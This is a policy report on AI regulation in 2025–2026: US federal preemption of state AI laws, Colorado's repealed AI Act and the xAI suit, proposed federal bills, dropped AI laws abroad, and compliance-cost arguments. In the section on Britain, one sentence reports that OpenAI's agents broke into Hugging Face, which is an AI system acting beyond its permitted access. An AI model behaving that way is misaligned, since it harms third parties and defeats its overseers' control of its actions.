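The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts also recognize two kinds of implied preemption. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress evidently left the states no room. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law in the same ways if Congress authorized the agency to issue it.

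Suppose a federal statute required a chatbot company to keep conversations for a year, and a state law required it to delete them within a month. The company could not obey both, so the federal statute would override the state law. If the federal statute didn't specify how long to keep conversations, the state law would normally remain in force.

An executive order cannot by itself override a state AI law, because neither the Constitution nor Congress gives the president that power. The president can tell officials to use their existing powers, such as suing a state or setting terms for a grant, but each action needs its own legal basis. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

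### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The ban exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

Republicans chose this bill because the Senate could pass it by simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other bills need 60 votes. The procedure excludes provisions that are not mainly about money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funds. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, 2025, the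 Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

That count overstates the opposition to preemption itself. A compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had collapsed the day before, and Cruz then voted for removal too.

By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Congressional leaders left it out in early December, and Trump turned to an executive order.

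### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws until Congress passes one.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
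| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, and still unpublished on June 22 |
| Commerce Department: make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Missed, and still unpublished on June 22 |
| FTC: explain when federal consumer law preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; proposed July 1 and still described as a proposal on November 29 |
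| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | On hold in June, for lack of a list |
| White House advisers: recommend a preemption statute | None | Published March 20 |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the three missed March deadlines. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom found in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that Commerce had still published nothing. Much of the order depended on Commerce's list of onerous state laws. Without it, no state could lose money for having such a law, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline never started to run. The law firm Baker Botts cited the missing list as one reason the task force had not yet sued anyone.

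The funding condition applied to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. States with onerous AI laws would lose "non-deployment" money, meaning funds not needed to build networks. The legal basis looks weak because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state clearly any conditions on grants to states and to relate them to the program's purpose, and the 2021 statute did not mention AI regulation. The order limits the condition to what federal law allows.

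The order also directed all agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. A state that accepted would keep its law on the books but stop enforcing it, much as federal agencies have done with some of their own rules.

The threat may have had some effect even though Commerce had not carried it out. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about mid-2026, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025, and suggested federal pressure as a possible reason. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change bills it disliked. But four legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could explain part of the drop.

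The FTC's proposal contains the most developed legal theory to come from the order. In its announcement, the FTC argued that a company may break the federal ban on deceptive business practices if it distorts its AI system's output to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. It said that Colorado's AI Act appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs, and that federal law therefore preempted the act where the two conflicted.

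This argument has a gap because the deception lies in hiding the adjustment. A company that changed a hiring tool to comply with Colorado law and disclosed the change would deceive nobody and could obey both laws. The statement would also be guidance, and judges decide for themselves what a statute preempts. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced, and that a federal agency would itself violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough.

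### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. The act covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the organizations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in treatment or impact that broke anti-discrimination law. The organizations using the systems also had to assess them every year and explain decisions that went against people. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

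The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed them to June 30, 2026, after failing to agree on amendments earlier that year.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026), it argued that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, and breached the guarantees of due process and equal protection. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, and it did so without waiting for the Commerce list.

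The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to a pause. He did not intend to write rules under the act until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until those rules were complete, according to a description of the joint motion by Proskauer, another law firm. A magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that companies would be safe from investigation and penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

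The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a motion that both sides had made. The magistrate's reasons, quoted in MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law approved* (2026), were practical, such as saving the cost of litigation, and no judge found anything wrong with the act. Jung therefore overstates the outcome by counting it as the task force's first legal victory and writing that the court "fully blocked enforcement".

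Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new act is due to apply from January 1, 2027.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care | No separate duty, though civil rights law still applies |
| Program for managing risks | Required of most users | Not required |
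| Impact assessment | Required of most users every year | Not required |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Developer's documentation for users | Includes how the developer tested for discrimination | Narrower: mainly uses, data and limitations |
| Notice that AI is involved | Required | Required |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Required |
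| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Required if technically feasible | Required, with limits |
| AI acquired for federal agencies | Mostly exempt | Exemption ended |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new act focuses on explanation, correction and human review, but the 2024 act already contained versions of all three. Ending the federal exemption formally widens the law's scope but may have little practical effect, because the Constitution already limits how far a state can regulate the federal government's operations.

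The protections lost in the rewrite are preventive. EPIC objected that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Suppose a lender's tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as others with similar finances. Under the 2024 act, the yearly assessment should have revealed the pattern, and the lender would have had to report it. Under the new act, each rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and a second look by a person, but nobody has to compare the groups. An explanation such as "short credit history" may be accurate without revealing the pattern.

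### Why Colorado changed its law

Efforts to change the act began before the federal pressure. When Polis signed it in 2024, he stated reservations about its burden on companies and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Technology firms and other employers lobbied for changes from then on. The legislature tried to amend the act in spring 2025 and postponed it that August, four months before Trump's order. In March 2026, a working group that Polis had convened published a proposal to repeal and replace the act. xAI sued three weeks later.

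The approaching start date also forced legislators to decide. If they had adjourned in May without acting, the law would have begun to apply on June 30, even though the governor disliked it and the attorney general had not yet written rules for it.

The federal government may still have influenced the result. Trump's order named Colorado's act as its only example of a bad state law, and the lawsuit made it harder to defend the duty to prevent discrimination, which the legislature then dropped. But the working group's draft had already abandoned that duty. Federal pressure probably made the repeal more certain and less embarrassing for its local supporters, but the main causes were in Colorado.

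### The constitutional arguments

xAI's argument about interstate commerce starts from the Constitution's grant of power over that commerce to Congress. Courts infer that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden trade excessively. An AI developer generally sells one model nationwide, so a duty to redesign it for Colorado might change what people in Ohio receive. Trump's order makes the same complaint about state laws that reach beyond state borders.

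The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Court upheld the ban, refusing to treat a law as invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Colorado's act, like California's ban, treated local and outside companies the same. A court could still strike down a state AI law whose burden on trade clearly outweighed its local benefit, but challengers seldom prove that.

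The strength of the free speech argument depends on which duty is challenged. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak, but courts are more lenient when the government requires purely factual statements in commerce. A requirement to tell applicants that a company uses AI would probably survive a challenge. xAI challenged the duty to prevent discrimination, which is more vulnerable, and said it would make developers reengineer outputs to fit the state's viewpoint. That argument is plausible for a chatbot answering questions about politics, but much less so for a credit score, which a lender uses to make a decision, not to express an opinion. Governments have long banned discrimination in such decisions.

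The most comparable ruling comes from California, where xAI sued in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A federal district court declined to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal is not a final decision, and the California law requires disclosure, whereas the duty xAI attacked in Colorado concerned AI outputs.

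The Justice Department argued on equal protection grounds that a duty to prevent unintended differences between groups compels companies to discriminate by race or sex. It also objected that the 2024 act exempted AI used to increase diversity. The first argument would threaten much more than AI law, since it applies equally to disparate-impact liability in federal employment law. The second is stronger because the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

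States argue that protecting residents from unfair decisions and dangerous products falls within their "police powers", the general authority over health, safety and welfare that the Constitution leaves to them. Courts have traditionally presumed that Congress does not displace state law in these areas unless it makes that purpose clear. This makes the argument a good answer to the FTC's theory, but it is weak against xAI's speech claim because police powers do not exempt a state from the First Amendment or equal protection. No court ruled on these questions before Colorado repealed its act, so the repeal left them all open.

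### The bills in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the four-page recommendation that the order had called for, asking Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the recommendation would also override state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. According to Just Security, it would probably displace state laws that make frontier developers report on safety, but leave ordinary negligence, product liability and discrimination law in place. States would keep control of child protection and their own purchasing, because Trump's order had barred the recommendation from proposing to preempt either.

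Members of Congress then offered different versions. Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would preempt state laws that conflict with its own provisions. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would write the federal testing center into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let agencies occupy the whole field and so implicitly preempt state law. That seems doubtful, because courts find field preemption where federal regulation is comprehensive, and these best practices would be voluntary.

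The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have preempted state rules aimed specifically at AI model development for three years, but kept state laws on how people deploy and use AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Even Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly. A few days later, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was offering Democrats and others its support for laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age checks in return for preemption.

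Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's abandoned reporting duty, and its obligations grow with a developer's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new model and tell a new Commerce Department official about serious safety incidents.
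- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire a licensed outside body to assess their controls continuously.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk after making a written finding, subject to court review. This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic.

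In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. According to the summary, the clause targets existing frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the word "new" could lead to a dispute over whether it covers laws already in force. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

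The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. On November 19, Trahan called for a further change to "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so a bill revised this way has better prospects than the original moratorium.

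| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties in their place | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| White House framework | Those with "undue burdens" | Few, and no new regulator | Recommendation only |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Those that conflict with it | The bill's own provisions | Discussion draft |
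| Future of AI Innovation Act | None expressly | None; voluntary practices | Introduced, not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Rules on model development, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, audits | Draft, partly reworked as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frontier transparency, audit and incident rules | Duties on the same subjects | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November proposal | Only less protective laws on those subjects | Duties on the same subjects | Proposed revision |

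### Preemption with and without a federal standard

Congress can displace state law without regulating in its place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from controlling air fares after Congress had decided to let the market set them. But the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not simply order states to pass or not to pass laws, so a preemption clause has to regulate private parties or give them rights. A moratorium might meet this requirement if it were drafted as a company's right to operate free of state AI rules.

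In a state that requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents and employers to tell applicants when AI ranks them, the 2025 moratorium would probably have suspended both rules without replacing them. Officials would have heard of fewer incidents, and fewer applicants would have known that AI ranked them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace only the incident rule. Federal officials would receive the incident reports and gain a power to stop a model, so the country as a whole would have more binding oversight of frontier models than before.

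This holds only if the federal standard serves the same purposes as the rules it displaces. The White House framework would remove mandatory state reporting while keeping federal review of models voluntary, so it is much closer to the moratorium. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If preemption began immediately, there could be months when neither the state's audit rules nor working federal ones applied.

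Moving a duty to Washington also lets the federal government alone decide whether to enforce it. An administration that disliked the standard could decline to enforce it, and a state that had lost its own law could do nothing. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue for penalties.

Floor preemption would protect states more fully, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. A state might require incident reports within a day but define "incident" narrowly, while the federal act allows more time but covers more kinds of failure. Neither law would be clearly stricter, and a developer facing both would probably ask a court to decide.

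## Dropping planned laws before they pass

Governments can also abandon planned AI oversight before it becomes law. No mechanism exists yet, so this is not strictly a rollback, but it still matters because companies start preparing for a law they expect, and the public may accept voluntary arrangements in the belief that binding ones will follow.

Politicians float many ideas that they never pursue, so this section counts a planned law as dropped only if the government published a text setting out the duties, or formally committed itself to legislate, and then decided to stop. A bill that runs out of time does not count unless the government later has a fair chance to revive it and declines. Plans in the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia meet these criteria to different degrees.

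### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. In most EU countries, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the claimant damage. When AI is involved, most of the evidence is in the company's files, and even an expert with access to them may struggle to trace an output to a specific mistake.

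The directive would have made this easier. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system if the claimant had a plausible case. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once the claimant had established a breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and the company could have rebutted both presumptions.

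Suppose a credit tool confuses a self-employed builder with someone else, the bank refuses her a loan, and she loses a contract. Under the directive, she could have asked a court for records of how the tool's maker checked its data. If the checks were poor, the court could have presumed that the poor checks caused the wrong score. She would still have had to show that she lost the contract because of the refusal and that her country's law compensates people for such a loss.

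The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive on February 11, 2025, in its work program for the year, saying it foresaw no agreement. Parliament was still considering the proposal, and its lead negotiator, Axel Voss, had opened a consultation on it only days earlier. But some lawmakers already thought the directive unnecessary because the EU had just rewritten its law on defective products. As of September 2026, Bauer found no successor under discussion.

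The rewritten Product Liability Directive now covers part of what the abandoned law would have covered. National governments had until December 9, 2026, to put it into their own law. It covers software and does not require proof of fault. Bauer notes that it also contains disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions, including one for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured by a faulty surgical robot may well be better off under the directive than under the abandoned law. The builder is not better off, because the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost contract. She might have a claim under data protection law.

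### Britain's law on frontier models

The British government formally committed to regulating AI but never published a bill. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative program, made a similar promise, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, had said the party would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI into law and make developers release their safety data, according to an opinion article in PoliticsHome.

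The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the planned bill would have required companies to hand over large models to the UK institute for testing. It also reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. They then delayed legislation again in favor of a "comprehensive" bill, which the consultancy SEC Newgate did not expect before mid-2026. In the meantime, more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament called for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

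In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy. Its work went to the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the government's aim as a stronger center that would drive growth across the country. Experts were divided (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

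The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained a seat at the Cabinet table, and a new AI taskforce reports directly to the prime minister. The budget also added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the abolition should not be treated as a cut in AI oversight. But a promise that had been one department's responsibility could now fall to any of several offices, which made it easier for each of them not to act on it.

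Members of Parliament tried to reopen the question that autumn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked Narayan what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses.

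In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI oversight, including that the government has no legal right to examine a model, developers have no duty to report incidents, and officials have no power to halt a release. The committee praised the UK institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk.

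The government's answers left some room for a law. In the October 12 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that expert institutions matter as much as statutes. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws against child labor had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The example also supports his critics, because Parliament gave those inspectors the right to enter factories, while the UK institute has more than 100 technical specialists but no comparable right.

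On November 30 Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He described the guardrails as the start of a conversation in an exchange with members of Parliament, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

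The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a clearer refusal a week later. He told the BBC on December 6 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and said no country could pass such a law alone.

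The first point is a reasonable worry, because Britain is a smaller market than the United States or the EU, and a developer could release a model there late or not at all. Officials also feared that the UK institute might lose its early access to American models if a law created a new regulator. But the Trump administration had already put that access at risk in 2026, though Britain had passed no such law. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, describes weeks of work with developers and the US government to keep the access.

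Reynolds's second point is too strong. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and several American states have passed laws on frontier models, although none of these laws appears to make government testing a condition of release. Liam Byrne, the Labour member who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company might still leave the British market, but it would lose its British customers.

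For now, Britain relies on the institute's negotiated access and on general law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that they had not used this power by October. A cybersecurity bill before Parliament would require essential services, data centers and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan is considering whether the bill should also cover near misses and loss of control over AI. But as ministers describe it, the bill mainly applies to organizations that might be attacked, so a hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, while the agent's developer might not have to.

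### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. Organizations responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, publish plain-language descriptions of them, and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit or, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, told a company to stop using a system. The worst offenses would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

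The bill had flaws. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies and the public could not tell whom it covered, and it placed the new AI commissioner inside the ministry that promoted the industry. In 2023 the government offered amendments, including a list of high-impact uses such as hiring and health care. A House committee was still studying the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on January 6, 2025, and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session and, with it, all unfinished government bills, including this one.

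The bill lapsed because Trudeau was trying to give his party time to choose a new leader, not because of a decision about AI, and many unrelated bills lapsed with it. The Liberals then won the election that April under Mark Carney, who appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said the government would put less weight on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits, and would not simply bring the old bill back. He argued that it was hard for Canada to constrain AI while the United States and China showed no wish to.

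The bill died in January, but the government did not abandon the plan until June. Solomon did not rule out narrower rules, and privacy legislation remained on his agenda. At the end of 2025, Canadians still relied on general privacy, consumer and human rights law, a directive on federal agencies' automated decisions, and a voluntary 2023 code for developers of generative AI.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

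In September 2024 the Australian government published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Organizations would have had to manage risks, check their data, test systems before and after release, allow human control, and keep records that outsiders could inspect. They would also have needed to tell people when AI was making decisions about them, give them a way to challenge the result, and prove compliance through a conformity assessment. The paper left open whether Parliament should adapt existing laws one by one, pass a framework law for adapting them, or write a single AI act.

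The government dropped the guardrails after winning a larger majority in May 2025, so a change of government cannot explain the decision. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan, published on December 2, 2025, set them aside. It relies instead on technology-neutral laws, the regulators who enforce them, and a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million to study risks and advise those regulators. Most of the guardrails remain in some form, but only as voluntary guidance.

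### Accidents and decisions

| Plan | Text or commitment | How it stopped | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Full draft, 2022 | Commission withdrew it in 2025 | Yes |
| UK frontier-model law | Manifesto and King's Speech, 2024 | Repeated delays, then a minister's rejection of compulsory testing | Partly |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Full bill, 2022 | Prorogation, then a decision not to revive it | Yes, from June 2025 |
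| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Detailed proposals, 2024 | National plan set them aside in December 2025 | Yes |

It is unclear whether Britain has dropped its planned AI law. Reynolds rejected one important duty in an interview, but the government has never formally withdrawn its 2024 promise. Changes of leadership and a crowded agenda explain only some of the delay, since the same party has governed throughout and found time for other AI measures, such as a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

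When a government openly drops a planned law, the public can at least examine its reasons. The Australian government had to defend its view that existing law was adequate, and the Commission had to defend its forecast. In 2025, British voters could learn only that the planned frontier-model law was late.

The governments also had different reasons. The Commission expected lawmakers to disagree, while Australia doubted that new duties were needed. British and Canadian ministers both worried about acting alone. That worry is partly reasonable for a country that imports its most capable models, but if every such country waits for the others, none will act. Burnham's answer is to seek an agreement through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Countries would still need to pass their own laws to make such an agreement binding on companies.

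### The case for existing law

Governments that drop a planned AI law usually point to the laws they already have. Discrimination, deception, negligence and the misuse of personal data are unlawful whether or not software is involved. Existing regulators also know their industries, so a medical regulator may judge a diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency would. A general AI law can duplicate existing laws, and its definitions may go out of date.

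Narayan went further in September 2026, arguing that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thinks this overstates the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban, and developers can buy licenses. Copyright also does not protect people whom a model might endanger. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not cover models trained in America and sold in Britain.

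The argument that existing law is enough works best for familiar harms with an identifiable victim. Even for these harms, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found British law "patchy and confused". People often do not know that AI affected them, and no single body coordinates the regulators. Developers can also use contracts to pass liability to their customers, who may be less able to find or fix a fault.

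General law works much less well for frontier models. A negligence claim compensates people after an accident, but officials can't use it to learn beforehand that a model can attack a power grid, and the victims of a large attack might never trace it to a particular developer. The Productivity Commission's advice to look for gaps first is sensible, provided the government then fills the gaps it finds. The business committee has in effect already looked for gaps in Britain, and several of the ten it found concern powers that no general law provides.

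## The argument that oversight is too burdensome

Governments that cut AI oversight usually point to the burden it places on companies. The White House called the requirements in Biden's AI order "onerous" when Trump replaced it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the case more fully to a House subcommittee (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). OpenAI and Google made similar points in their submissions on the AI Action Plan, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes at length. In Europe, Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness warned that excessive regulation may hold back the digital economy, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025).

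Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. Complying with AI rules costs companies a lot.
2. These costs slow innovation and favor large firms.
3. If American companies slow down, China will take the lead.
4. Different rules in different places multiply the costs.
5. Rules written while the technology is changing quickly will be wrong.
6. Existing law already covers the harms.

The argument's conclusion is that governments should remove AI-specific oversight or not create it, though few advocates go quite that far. Thierer, for example, wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models, but also wants the Commerce Department's testing center to oversee those models' safety, with more authority and money if necessary.

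### What compliance costs

California commissioned one of the more detailed cost estimates from economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University. It covers new regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. The regulations require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data, tell people about certain automated decisions, and let them opt out.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, Rinehart (2025) examines the figures. After talking to people in industry, the economists assumed that a firm's first risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40, for a total of $6,768. Later years would cost 15% to 30% as much. The notices and opt-outs would take programmers another 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810.

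The main official figure for frontier developers is the Commerce Department's estimate that its proposed reporting rule would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that this was much too low. Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, thought the rule could cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Businesses have as much reason to overestimate the burden as the department had to underestimate it. In 2018, Congress's audit office reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates and found serious errors, including one estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

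Rinehart instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work required. For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. For the Commerce rule, the estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low. That may be true, but chatbot estimates that differ fourfold are poor evidence for it. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* used the same method on another California bill and estimated that it would cost the whole economy anywhere from billions of dollars to the low trillions.

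Rinehart's totals for the whole economy also appear to be about ten times too high. The California study estimated that the risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. That comes to at most $765 million over ten years, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion. The totals for automated decisions seem to contain the same error, but it does not affect the costs per firm.

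Other widely used figures are hard to interpret. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary, cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system. It also cites a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California, but that figure covers privacy and cybersecurity rules in general. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The real burden is smaller than any of these figures to the extent that a careful company would have done the testing and documentation anyway.

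### A frontier developer and a firm of 50

If five frontier developers shared the 5,000 hours that Commerce estimated, and lawyers did all the work at the $100.61 an hour in California's study, each company would pay $100,610 a year. The FRONTIER Act, the bill now before the House, would treat a developer as large only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year.

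Suppose a firm with 50 employees and $5 million in yearly revenue uses one AI tool to rank job applicants and must meet duties like California's. It could assess the tool in-house or hire a consultant at $148 an hour, the market rate Rinehart cites.

| Duty | Calculation | First-year cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: reporting | 1,000 hours × $100.61 | $100,610 | 0.03% of AI spending |
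| Frontier developer: reporting, at Wan's highest figure | None given | $815,500 | 0.24% of AI spending |
| Firm of 50: assessment by its own staff | 120 hours × $56.40 | $6,768 | 0.14% of revenue |
| Firm of 50: assessment by a consultant | 120 hours × $148 | $17,760 | 0.36% of revenue |
| Firm of 50: own assessment, plus notices and opt-outs | $6,768 + 360 hours × $91.14 | $39,578 | 0.79% of revenue |

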